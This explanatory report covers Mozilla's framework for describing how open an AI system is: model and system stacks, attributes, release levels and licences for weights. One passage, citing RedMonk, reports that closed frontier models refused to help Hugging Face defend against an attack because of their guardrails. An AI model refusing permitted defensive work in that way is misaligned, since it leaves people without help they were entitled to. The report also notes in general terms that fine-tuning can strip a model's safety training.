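# Mozilla's framework for describing how open an AI system is

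## What Mozilla published in August 2026

On 20 August 2026, Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, presented a framework for describing which parts of an AI system the developer has released to the public, and on what terms. Mozilla is the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox web browser. Surman's blog post, Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* (2026), introduces a longer article in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery.

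Surman and his co-authors prefer to describe an AI system's openness part by part (training data, code, model weights, documentation and more), while people who argue about AI policy tend to call whole systems "open" or "closed". They do this because a company can release one part and keep another secret, and what outsiders can do with the system depends on which parts they get.

The framework was more than two years old, although the post's title implied it was new. Mozilla had also described it as new when announcing it in May 2024, in *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence*.

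### What a foundation model consists of

The framework deals with foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but image generators such as Stable Diffusion also count.

A developer begins with an architecture, a fixed series of calculations containing a very large number of adjustable values called weights. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* defines weights as numerical parameters, learned during training, that determine how the model generates its output. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a program feeds the model passages of training data (for a language model, often snapshots of the web) and has it predict the next piece of text. The program compares each prediction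 with the real text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned.

Some model names include the number of weights in billions. Mistral-7B has about 7 billion and Llama-2-70B about 70 billion. At two bytes per weight, Llama-2-70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, so a frontier laboratory's most expensive product may be a file that fits on an ordinary external drive. That is why releasing the weights is so consequential, and the developer can't undo it.

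Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a smaller dataset chosen for a specific purpose. Thousands of sample questions and answers can turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and a collection of legal documents can make a model better at law. Developers also use preference data, in which people compare answers and mark the better one, to shape a model's style and teach it what to refuse. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them at a small fraction of the cost of pre-training, whether to adapt a model to a hospital's records or, maliciously, to remove its refusals.

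### Why the four freedoms of software fit models badly

The term "open source" comes from software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a program that a computer can run. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, held that every user should have four freedoms: to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, applied the same four freedoms to AI in an April 2024 draft.

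For ordinary software, a single release secures all four. Anyone with the source code and a compiler can rebuild the program, often within minutes on a laptop, then change a line and test the result. No single file makes this possible for a model. Marda (2024), then at Mozilla, described the difficulty in *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, a report on the workshop from which the framework came. Software had a clear boundary between the code, the compiler and the finished program, Marda wrote, whereas a model's behaviour comes from algorithms, code, hardware and data together.

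Two of the freedoms, to use the model and to share it, are largely preserved for people who have the weights and the code that runs them, provided the licence allows it and they can afford the hardware. Studying the model is harder. A weights file is a list of billions of numbers with no comments to explain them. Many researchers experiment on those numbers, but some of what they most want to know concerns the data, such as where a bias came from or whether the model had already seen the questions in the test that its developer reports.

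Modification is the hardest case. Fine-tuning can change a great deal without access to the original data, but it can't do everything. The framework's 2024 text, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al.), gives the example of a model that has learned from fraudulent data, or from data whose owners have withdrawn their consent. There seems to be no simple way to remove that information short of retraining the whole system, which requires the dataset, the training code and enough money.

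Developers disagree about what counts as the "source code" of a model. Basdevant and colleagues report that some liken training to compilation, which would make the dataset the source, while others point out that people retrain and fine-tune models all the time without the original dataset. The two sides have different modifications in mind. The weights are enough to add a skill, but not to remove a source from the training data or check what the data included.

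Cost further weakens the comparison with open-source software. Compiling a program costs almost nothing, so people who have the source code can build it themselves. Tan and Vincent (2025) describe open source as a compromise between community and commerce that worked for operating systems and cloud computing but is breaking down for the largest models because they are so expensive to train. Even complete instructions for training such a model are useful only to those who can pay to follow them. Basdevant and colleagues say openness lets organisations customise a model, but concede that adapting a large one still takes heavy investment in processors, so influence may stay with well-funded laboratories. Marda adds that data may remain closed because it is costly or legally sensitive, rather than because a developer chose secrecy.

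Complete releases exist, but they are exceptions. In February 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published its first OLMo models with the full datasets, the training and evaluation code, the training logs and more than 500 intermediate versions of the weights. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, notes in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that a public consortium in Switzerland has since released a national model with its weights, data and training code. In the same publication, Mozilla's analysts examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of Open Source AI requires.

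Several writers outside Mozilla's circle have concluded that the term "open source AI" is misleading. In *Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) replace it with "open spectrum AI". *AI Openness* (2025) calls the term "a misleading legacy" in a section heading. Mozilla has instead moved toward the term. The title of its 2024 text used only "openness", while the 2026 title puts "open source" in front, even though one of the few points on which Basdevant and colleagues recorded agreement was that open weights do not necessarily mean open source. *Openness as Antidote* (2026), Columbia IGP's summary of the new article, stresses the need for precise definitions but describes training data as "the code used to train and operate systems". This is probably an editing error, but it would mislead a reader new to the field.

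### From a workshop to a journal

The project began as advocacy. In October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Surman drafted an open letter with Ayah Bdeir, then an adviser to Mozilla, and Camille François of Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics (IGP). According to IGP, the letter argued that openness is the remedy for AI's safety problems rather than their cause. More than 1,800 people signed it.

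Four months later, on 29 February 2024, Mozilla and the institute held the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI. It brought together over 40 scholars and practitioners from start-ups, larger companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society, according to Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024). Participants included people from IBM, the Linux Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They worked from a background paper that a smaller group had written beforehand.

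The first draft of the framework came out on 27 March 2024 in Marda's readout, with a warning that its diagrams were still under revision. That draft listed guardrails, such as content filters, among the artifacts that make up a model, alongside code and data. Mozilla published the revised framework on 21 May 2024, the week of the next AI summit, in Seoul. The revised version moved safeguards into a separate group of attributes that can attach to any part of a system, and it covered the whole product around the model rather than only the model.

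Scholars outside the project then began to use it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of fourteen open language model projects, cites the framework and the Open Source Initiative's definition among several attempts to bring order to the vocabulary. The organisers held a second convening, on safety. François, Péran and colleagues published its proceedings in June 2025 as *A Different Approach to AI Safety*.

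The journal article, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence* by François and colleagues, is the third substantial text in a series, and it appeared while Washington was arguing over whether to restrict open models. Its opening closely follows that of the 2024 version. Both say that definitions of open source software do not carry over easily to AI, propose a descriptive framework, and state that they intentionally give no definitive list of requirements. The newer text puts more weight on shared terms, defines "shared", and acknowledges that the term "AI" itself has critics. The detailed account of the framework's parts comes from the 2024 text. The evidence for the 2026 changes is Surman's post, Columbia's summary and a published excerpt from the article, which do not show how much the individual components were revised.

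### The authors and their interests

Sixteen people signed the 2024 text, and none listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an affiliation. Six listed Mozilla or its subsidiary Mozilla.ai, including Surman, Bdeir and the first author, the technology lawyer Adrien Basdevant. The others included Yann LeCun of Meta, Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University.

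Most of these organisations had something to gain from a favourable view of openness. Mozilla traces its origins to a fight against one company's attempt to control access to the web, and Krikorian sees "the same play" under way in AI. In the Financial Times' *Open source could pop the AI bubble — and soon*, Surman argues that open models may lower the valuations of companies that sell closed ones. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models and still has a commercial interest in openness. On 10 August 2026, Fortune's *Open Source* page reported that the company had new open-weight models and that Mark Zuckerberg had complained about American "restrictions". The Linux Foundation was finishing its own rating scheme, and the Open Source Initiative, whose sponsors include large technology companies, was drafting its definition. In *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026), the Initiative's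 director, Duane O'Brien, describes lobbying the White House for open models this year.

The workshop contributed to lobbying from the start. According to Mozilla's *Policy Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, participants agreed on the need to "explore and advocate for" an approach with several dimensions. When the US Department of Commerce asked for comments on open models that same February, Meta, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face referred to the convening in their replies.

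This probably doesn't matter very much for the core of the framework, since anybody can check whether a developer has published a dataset, regardless of who wrote the list that includes datasets. The slant is easier to see in the commentary. The 2024 appendix describes what "more openness" would make possible for nearly every part of a system, but it has no matching column for harms. Marda had said of the first draft that its examples concentrate on benefits and that this doesn't mean there are no risks. Basdevant and colleagues do discuss risks, including how easily outsiders can strip a model's safety training, but mostly in a separate appendix of disputed questions.

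Members of the group also disagreed with one another. The Open Source Initiative wants a yes-or-no test, and in July 2023 it had declared that Meta's licence for Llama 2 was not open source. Less than a year later, its director and Meta's chief AI scientist signed the same paper. Both are unlikely to have signed a text that ruled on who deserves the label, which may be one reason the paper only describes openness. The Open Source Initiative's *Exploring openness in AI* states that defining Open Source AI was never the goal of the convening.

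### The three questions in the post

Surman begins Mozilla's post with three questions he considers unsettled: what meaningful openness requires, where the guardrails should be, and who gets a say in setting them. He writes that this is "exactly the gap" his group set out to close.

On the first, Surman and his co-authors offer a vocabulary but deliberately do not name a correct level of openness. An official deciding whether a model qualifies as open gets a good list of things to examine but no threshold. On the second, Surman argues that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because the filters, the setting in which people use it and the rules around it matter just as much. With open weights, however, whoever downloads the model builds that surrounding system and can leave out the filters. He offers least on the third. He wants developers, researchers and regulators to weigh the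 trade-offs case by case in a common language, but does not say whose judgement should prevail when they disagree.

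## How the framework divides an AI system into parts

The common language Surman hopes for depends on agreement about the parts of an AI system. In the May 2024 text, Basdevant and colleagues start with the model, then add the technology around it, and finally describe properties, such as licences, that can apply to any part. They call the model's own parts the model stack, and the model together with everything around it the system stack. Engineers use "stack" to mean layers of technology that depend on one another.

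### The model stack

The model stack has three kinds of component: datasets, code and weights. An appendix splits these into seventeen narrower components: five datasets, seven types of code and five sets of weights.

The datasets roughly follow the order a developer uses them: pre-training data, fine-tuning data, preference data, test questions for evaluating the model, and evaluation prompts, which are the instructions testers put around each question. The prompts have their own entry because even spacing and punctuation can noticeably change a language model's score. The code includes programs that clean the data, train and fine-tune the model, and deliver its answers to users. The weights include the result of pre-training, snapshots from earlier in the training (checkpoints), fine-tuned versions, compressed versions and small add-ons, and the weights of reward models. A reward model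 is a separate model that learns from preference data to rank another model's answers.

Few models will have all seventeen parts. For example, a developer who never collected preference data has no preference dataset to release and probably no reward model. When a part is missing from a description, outsiders can't always tell whether it doesn't exist or the developer has withheld it. Basdevant and colleagues suggest that developers explain why they haven't shared something, and they think the explanation may itself contribute to openness. They also expect people to adapt the list to other types of model, such as image generators.

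Some of the boundaries are untidy. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, is listed as code in the model stack, although most engineers would call it infrastructure, which has its own layer in the framework. vLLM, which makes language models cheaper to run, appears under two headings. This hardly matters when describing a release in words, but it would matter when counting the open parts.

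### The system stack

The framework places the model above the infrastructure needed to run its weights, such as processors, and below the product, which includes the user interface (the page or window where people type). It cites the European Union's AI Act for the separation of models from systems. The Act's drafters wrote that a model needs further components, "such as for example a user interface", before it becomes a system.

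The framework's main example is a chatbot. Suppose a company downloads an open model, adds a moderation filter (a separate program that checks messages for harmful content), and builds a web page for its customers. It also keeps logs of how they use the service. The model is as open as before, and anyone else can download the same weights. But the company may keep the filter, the web page's code and the logs to itself, and so have a closed product built on an open model. A researcher who tests the downloaded weights may not learn why the chatbot refused a particular request, because the filter may have caused the refusal. The logs also create a privacy risk that the weights alone did not.

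In another example, a developer builds a search tool that looks up documents and has the model answer from them. The tool needs software to coordinate these steps and perhaps a cache to store earlier results for reuse. Again, the developer can publish or withhold these additions, however open the model is.

Conversely, a developer can publish all the code for an app that sends its users' questions to a closed model over the internet. The app is open source software in the ordinary sense, but its users can't inspect the model that produces the answers.

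The system layers are the least developed part of the 2024 text. Its appendix has entries for the seventeen model components and for the attributes, but none for infrastructure or products, which appear only in the diagrams and a few examples. This is odd, given the text's warning against focusing on the weights. The gap also matters more now than in 2024, because many developers offer their models as agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. An agent's abilities depend heavily on the tools and permissions its developer gives it, and the framework provides little guidance for describing those tools and permissions.

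### Components and attributes

An attribute attaches to a component. The framework's example is the licence on a set of weights. The weights are a file, which the developer can release or keep. The licence is a legal text that sets out what people may do with the file, and it has no purpose without one. Two developers could release the same component with different attributes if they published identical weights, one under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, and the other under a licence that forbids commercial use.

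The framework has three groups of attributes:

- Documentation includes information about the data, research papers and model cards, which are factsheets on a model's purpose, design and test results.
- Licensing includes separate licences for data, code and models.
- Safeguards include filters and safety training, but also usage policies and the way the developer releases the model, for example to vetted testers before the general public.

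Separating components from attributes prevents a common confusion. The description "released under an open licence" is incomplete unless it specifies which component the licence covers, because the licence might apply to the code and not to the weights. Basdevant and colleagues note that some other frameworks overlook this distinction. It was also unclear in the project's own first draft. *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024) sorted everything under three headings (AI artifacts, documentation and distribution) and had no general category for properties that attach to other parts.

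The revised version still has some awkward cases. Letting only registered users download the weights makes the weights less open, but it also counts as a safeguard. A model that the developer has fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests appears among the components as fine-tuned weights and among the safeguards as "aligned weights". Llama Guard, a Meta model that checks other models' inputs and outputs, is a safeguard in the framework, but it also has its own weights, training data and licence. The framework seems to classify items partly by what they are and partly by what they are for.

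Surman himself blurs the distinction in his August 2026 post for Mozilla, where he counts documentation among the "component parts" of an AI system, next to data, code and weights. Columbia IGP includes documentation in a similar list. Both texts are short summaries for a general audience, so this may be loose wording rather than a change of mind.

The main diagram, which Mozilla also used to announce the 2024 text, shows the whole framework as six boxes. The table below splits the box for model components into the three kinds of component.

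| Part | Place in the framework | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets | Model stack | Pre-training, fine-tuning, preference and evaluation data; evaluation prompts |
| Code | Model stack | Programs for preparing data, training, fine-tuning and running the model |
| Weights | Model stack | Pre-trained, intermediate, fine-tuned and compressed weights; add-ons; reward models |
| Infrastructure | System stack, below the model | Processors and other computing resources |
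| Product and user interface | System stack, above the model | For example, a chat page, an external moderation filter or usage logs |
| Documentation | Attribute | Data documentation, model cards, publications |
| Licensing | Attribute | Licences for data, code and models |
| Safeguards | Attribute | Type of release, usage policies, guardrails |

A complete description would be long. For each of the seventeen model components, someone would have to find out whether the developer had released it and describe its documentation, licence and any safeguards. That makes 68 answers before they get to the product, though many would be "not applicable".

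### Four tenets and no requirements

Before presenting the framework, Basdevant and colleagues set out four tenets:

1. People must consider openness in both the model stack and the system stack.
2. Openness in AI takes different forms, which leaves room for more exact terms, such as "open data" and "open weights", and for new criteria.
3. The field needs better agreement on the benefits and risks of opening each component or attribute, and on how to do it.
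4. Safety must be a core consideration, and nobody can assess it properly from the model alone.

The call for better agreement is a research agenda. The tenets on stacks and safety largely make the same point, that a product differs from the model inside it. The idea that openness takes different forms probably shapes the framework most, because it means people can reasonably want different combinations of open parts.

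This is also why the paper calls its framework descriptive. It deliberately does not list what a developer must release for a system to deserve the word "open". The framework is like the list of ingredients on a food label, which is separate from the rule that decides which products may carry the word "organic".

Mozilla's framework describes how open an AI system is and leaves it to others to add requirements, because those depend on what people want openness for. As the paper puts it, often "one does not pursue AI openness for openness' sake". A start-up may care mostly about getting the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, whereas someone tracing the source of a model's biases needs the pre-training data. Openness could also fall short for one purpose, such as security, and still be valuable for another, such as competition. To show how others might add requirements, the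 paper lays the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework (MOF), which sorts models into three classes, over its own diagram.

This is a good reason not to write a single list for all purposes, but Basdevant and colleagues could still have written a separate list for each. Marda reports that workshop participants thought developers would find it useful to have a guide that turned goals into recommendations about which parts to open, and how. Basdevant and colleagues did not provide one. They did not even settle which components a researcher needs to reproduce a model, and which would be enough to repeat only its evaluation.

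The group may also have been closer to agreeing on a general minimum than the lack of a list suggests. In its appendix on disputed questions, it says that experts disagree about what a developer must share for a model to count as open source, but it reports "common agreement" that the weights, the architecture and the code for training, testing and running the model should be open source. The main remaining dispute was over the training data. A short list with the data marked as unresolved would have given an official more information than no list, though it would also have come close to ruling on labels, which the group wanted to avoid.

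### The missing scale

Basdevant and colleagues write that developers can release each part "more or less openly", but don't define any levels of openness. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published 154 checkpoints for each of its sixteen Pythia models, along with tools for reconstructing exactly how it fed the data to the models. Another developer might publish three checkpoints and no tools. Both would have released "intermediate training checkpoints", but the framework has no standard terms for the difference.

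Datasets pose the same problem. One developer might summarise the training data in a paragraph, another might let approved researchers examine it, and a third might put it online for anyone to copy. Two careful people using the framework could disagree about whether to call a summary "partly open" or "closed", because the text provides no way to decide.

The workshop did consider levels. Marda's readout included a diagram showing a range of levels that a developer could choose from for each part of the stack. The May text has no equivalent for the framework's own parts and doesn't explain why. The reason may be a lack of agreement, since one of the controversies listed in the appendix is what criteria a dataset should meet to count as "open".

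They also give no rule for weighing one part against another, which is easier to defend. In Marda's diagram, a path connected choices about different parts, because some benefits appear only when a developer opens several parts together. Reproducing a piece of research might require code, data and weights. A researcher who has only the code and data may be unable to reproduce the result, so it would be misleading to call the release two-thirds reproducible. Similarly, Basdevant and colleagues write that researchers studying how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data benefit from having the datasets, the architecture and the checks on data quality together. A fixed set of weightings would miss such combinations. It would also build in a view of what openness is for, which the authors wanted to leave to others.

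That defence doesn't apply to levels of openness within a single part. Someone can record whether a dataset is downloadable, available on request or only summarised without taking a view on how much datasets matter. Such a scale would be as descriptive as the list of parts, and without one the descriptions are harder to compare.

People who have since used the framework have had to add a scale. Current AI is a non-profit founded at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and Bdeir, who co-wrote the framework, now works there. According to Willison's *Open Source AI Gap Map* (2026), it launched an index of open source AI projects around the start of July 2026. The index covers 421 products in detail: 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects. Its makers, quoted in beSpacific's *Introducing Current AI’s Open Source Gap Map*, write that their categories descend "directly"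 from the 2024 convening. They use the three layers of the system stack: model components, product and infrastructure. They also score each product for openness, capability and adoption, which the framework does not do.

The index is fairly good evidence that the division into layers works for sorting real projects, although Bdeir's position makes it a less independent test. It is weaker evidence for the attributes, which are not among its layers. The index also divides the layers into fourteen categories and draws on other sources, including the MOF, so the framework deserves only part of the credit.

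Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* compares sixteen releases using three marks: "yes", "partial / gated" and "no". This scale is crude, but it lets a reader compare two models at a glance, which the framework alone does not.

### Closed services and governance

Basdevant and colleagues concentrate on systems whose weights people can at least download, which leaves out many of the best-known chatbots. A company that keeps its weights secret may still publish test results, a research paper and a usage policy. It may also offer an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to the model. The framework's attributes could describe some of this, but Basdevant and colleagues offer little help in telling closed services apart.

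Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* draws finer distinctions, with four levels of access to weights. The lowest three are for closed models with no API, with an API that limits which parts of the output users can see, and with an ordinary API, in that order. The top level requires open weights.

The focus on downloadable weights also fits awkwardly with the decision to set no requirements, because it makes the weights something like a requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* similarly uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless otherwise stated, which is close to the single label that Surman wants people to stop using. Current AI avoids the comparison with closed systems. According to a statement in The Living Library's *Open Source AI Gap Map*, this is intentional, because Current AI wants to show what builders still need to make. That is reasonable for an organisation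 deciding what to fund, but less helpful in a policy debate, where people often want to know how an open model compares with a closed one.

The 2026 summaries appear to add governance to the structure. Columbia IGP lists it beside data, code, weights and documentation as something that can be open to different degrees. Surman mentions "governance structures" only as part of the surrounding system that affects safety. These are different ideas. Open governance could mean that outsiders can see how a project makes decisions or take part in them, as in many open source software projects. Governance as a safety measure could mean that a company has rules and enforces them, perhaps entirely in private.

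The 2024 text had no category for either. Its nearest entries were acceptable use policies and channels for reporting harm, both under safeguards. The workshop's participants had discussed adding the make-up of the developer's organisation, its takedown policies, hardware and environmental impact, but none of these became a category. Neither 2026 summary defines governance, and it does not appear in the published excerpt of the article by François and colleagues. It could be a new category or a broader name for the old policies and reporting channels. There is also no sign of a new scale. Surman calls openness a "gradient" but doesn't name any steps on it.

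Nobel and colleagues include more in an AI system. Their components range from computing power to labour, and each can be open to a different degree. Basdevant and colleagues place hardware in the infrastructure layer, but their detailed list includes computing power and the work of data labellers only as things for a developer to document. Under their approach, a developer who published full details of both would have good documentation, even though no other developer would have the processors and the staff.

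## Weights, code and their licences

Weights and code make up twelve of the seventeen model components in the framework. Holding these files gives an outsider more control over a model than using it through an API. Some developers let API customers fine-tune a model, but they keep the new weights on their own machines and choose which fine-tuning methods to offer.

### What each kind of weights makes possible

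Pretrained weights come from the most expensive stage of training. Anyone who has them can train the model further for purposes the developer never planned, such as adding a language that hardly appeared in the original data. Researchers can also study the model's internals. Basdevant and colleagues mention that this access is needed for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which internal calculations produce a model's behaviour.

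For example, the commercial coding tool Cursor built its Composer model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson, who wrote in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had used to train the base, far more than the light fine-tuning that an API usually offers. Building on other people's weights has become common. According to Hugging Face (2026), most of the trending models created in 2025 either came from China or derived from a Chinese model.

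Intermediate checkpoints are mainly useful for research. A researcher with only the finished weights can tell that a model recites a passage from its training data, but not when the model memorised it. EleutherAI used the checkpoints of its Pythia models to test whether a model is more likely to memorise passages that it reads late in training, and found that the order made little difference. An API customer can't run such a study, because developers sell access only to finished models. Few commercial developers publish checkpoints. Size is one obstacle. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, takes up 1.56 terabytes, so 154 checkpoints of it (the number EleutherAI published for each Pythia model) would fill about 240 terabytes. Developers may also not want rivals to see how the training went.

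Most people download fine-tuned weights, because these include the training that makes a model follow instructions. API customers use fine-tuned models too, so the advantage of having the fine-tuned weights is control. The model stays the same until its holder changes it, confidential data can stay on site, and no provider can close the account or add a new filter.

Open-weight models can be useful when closed models refuse a legitimate request. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an article by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, describes a 2026 attack on Hugging Face by "rogue OpenAI elements". Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their guardrails made them refuse, so it defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The same lack of restrictions would be just as useful to an attacker, which is why the removal of safeguards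 is central to the safety debate.

The framework's fourth kind, compressed and adapter weights, covers two ways of reducing the computing resources needed to use or change a model. Compression often means quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. The published files use little more than half a byte per weight, so Moonshot's release is already heavily compressed. People who hold the weights can compress them further and test how much quality they lose. API customers must use whatever version the provider runs, and may not know which one it is.

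An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while leaving the original weights alone. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model stores its weights in tables of numbers called matrices. Instead of retraining a matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many. Adapters therefore take relatively little computing power to train and are easy to share, and one copy of a model can serve a dozen specialised uses by switching between them. But an adapter only works with the model it was made for, so an "open" adapter for a closed model is of little use to anyone without access to that model.

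API customers rarely get access to the reward model behind a commercial chatbot. Someone with the reward model's weights can generate, for example, sixteen answers to each question, keep the one it scores highest, and train another model on the selected answers. Basdevant and colleagues list this technique, called rejection sampling, among the benefits of opening reward models. An auditor could also look for bad answers that score well, which would reveal what the developer's training had accidentally encouraged. Some developers do publish reward models. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a blog post for the OpenMDW project, includes them in a count of models released under OpenMDW, a licence written for AI.

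### Code that runs a model and code that rebuilds it

Data-processing code removes duplicates, filters out poor text and splits the rest into the short pieces that a model processes. With this code, outsiders can see what the developer chose to discard, even without the data. Pre-training code sets out the architecture and settings such as how far each step shifts the weights, so others can repeat the method on different data. Fine-tuning code makes specialised versions cheaper to build and lets safety researchers test new ways of training a model to behave.

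Inference code runs the finished model and includes free programs such as vLLM and FlashAttention. Distributed computing libraries, such as DeepSpeed, divide the work among many processors, which is necessary when a model is too big for one.

Developers nearly always make sure inference code is available, because nobody can use the weights without it. Moonshot AI gives instructions for running Kimi K3 with several open source programs, including vLLM. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the company also published some of its own infrastructure: fast low-level code for one of the model's main calculations, a library that passes data between machines, and tools for running AI agents on a large scale. All of this helps other companies run big models efficiently, but it isn't enough to rebuild K3.

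The code for rebuilding a model is much harder to get. General training libraries are public, but the data filters and exact settings for a particular model usually are not, though OLMo is one exception. Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026, and TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that none of the 40 that weren't closed qualified as Open Source AI under categories published by the G7 group of governments. Either missing code or missing information about the data can disqualify a model, and the survey doesn't show which was more often the problem.

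### Levels of access

Developers also differ in how they let people access a model. In February 2023 the policy researcher Irene Solaiman described six levels of access, which Basdevant and colleagues summarise in their review of earlier work. The last column below adds what developers can do if they later change their minds.

| Level | What outsiders get | How the developer can end access |
| --- | --- | --- |
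| Fully closed | Nothing | There is none to end |
| Gradual or staged | Access for a few people, then for more | Stop before the next stage |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Close the site |
| Cloud or API | Use from their own programs | Close the account or retire the model |
| Downloadable | Copies of the weights | Impossible for copies already made |
| Fully open | The weights with the code and data behind them | Impossible for copies already made |

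Staged release fits awkwardly in this list because it describes a process over time and can end at any of the later levels. OpenAI made it famous in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing worries about spam and offensive output, and published the weights nine months later. Gated release restricts who gets the files rather than when. A developer may ask everyone to register, or give only vetted researchers the weights or fine-tuning access. Developers can combine the two methods.

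Supporters of staged release argue that each step gives experts time to study how people use the model and to fix problems before more people have it. Some researchers want outside auditors to approve a model before its developer publishes the weights. How much this would help depends on whether problems show up while the developer still controls the model, because auditors can't test every version that others will later make from it. Staging also protects people only if the developer is willing to stop the release.

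Delays in releasing weights now often have more to do with money than with safety. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform from 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish them at all. RedMonk thinks safety reviews explained most of the early delays, but that commercial motives are now a much more likely cause. Meta released the weights of one early Llama model on the day it was announced, took 96 days for a version of Llama 3.1, and never released those of its largest model, Behemoth.

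After publication, the developer can take down its own page, but that doesn't affect anyone who has already downloaded the files. The weights run without contacting the developer, so it can't disable them remotely. People also repost them. At least one Hugging Face user has uploaded a copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, in 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. The developer has little legal recourse, because the Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use, is expressly irrevocable, and even a licence that could be terminated would be hard to enforce against thousands of unknown people.

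This permanence also means that developers can't force anyone to install a correction. A developer that discovers a serious flaw can publish a better version and ask people to switch, whereas an API provider can replace the model for everybody overnight. But a hospital that has tested one version can keep using it for years, and a researcher can repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model.

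### Why a software licence fits weights poorly

Software licences mostly rely on copyright. The author of a program owns the copyright in its text, and the licence lets others copy it under certain conditions. Weights may have no copyright to license, because they are calculated automatically and the law has not settled whether the result counts as a creative work. Michael Dolan, a senior lawyer at the Linux Foundation, told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data". Basdevant and colleagues take a similar view and recommend open source licences for the code and open content licences for data.

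A model release may involve other rights, including patents and the special protection that European law gives databases. Software licences don't always cover these. They also tend not to mention a model's output, which matters because of distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's answers. An API customer can do this without access to the weights. According to RedMonk, companies that object usually rely on their terms of service, because a copyright claim would be uncertain.

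Not everybody thinks the mismatch is serious. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that applying the more permissive open source licences to models is fairly straightforward. His view is easier to defend for those licences than for restrictive ones. If nobody owned the copyright in a set of weights, users with a permissive licence would lose very little, since they could already do nearly anything with the files. A developer relying on restrictions could lose a great deal, because it might have to show that a user had agreed to a contract, which would be difficult if the user had got the files from somebody else.

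### Permissive and restricted licences

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow any use, including commercial use and modification. People who pass on the material must keep the licence text and copyright notices. Apache 2.0 also requires them to note their changes and explicitly covers patents.

Licences with use restrictions forbid particular activities, such as surveillance or spreading misinformation. The OpenRAIL family of these licences was written for AI models. Meta's Llama licence forbids using Llama to train competing models. Use restrictions let developers object to harmful uses while still sharing the weights. But developers have to find out about a violation first, and a licence is unlikely to deter people who intend serious harm. Fontana complains that the restrictions are often elaborate and hard to interpret, so careful companies bear the legal cost.

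Licences with commercial thresholds are free for most people, but large businesses must meet extra conditions. Llama's licence has both a threshold and use restrictions. Some developers charge or vet every business, not just large ones. For example, BestHub reports that the licence for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.7 bars all commercial use without written permission.

The leading releases of 2026 vary widely, even within one company. The table draws on RedMonk, Moonshot's licence and Dolan's (2026) submission to the Open Source Initiative, in *For Approval*.

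| Model | Developer | Licence | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Its own | Large hosting companies need an agreement; large products must display the model's name |
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion weights | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices and state changes |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion weights | Alibaba | Its own | Restricts commercial use |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | OpenMDW-1.1 | Keep notices; rights end for those who sue over the model |
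| Laguna S 2.1 | Poolside | OpenMDW-1.1 | As for Nemotron |

Alibaba released the smaller Qwen model on permissive terms and kept commercial control of the larger one. In August Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a small model under Apache 2.0, but RedMonk noted in early September that the weights had still not appeared, so nobody could yet use them under that licence.

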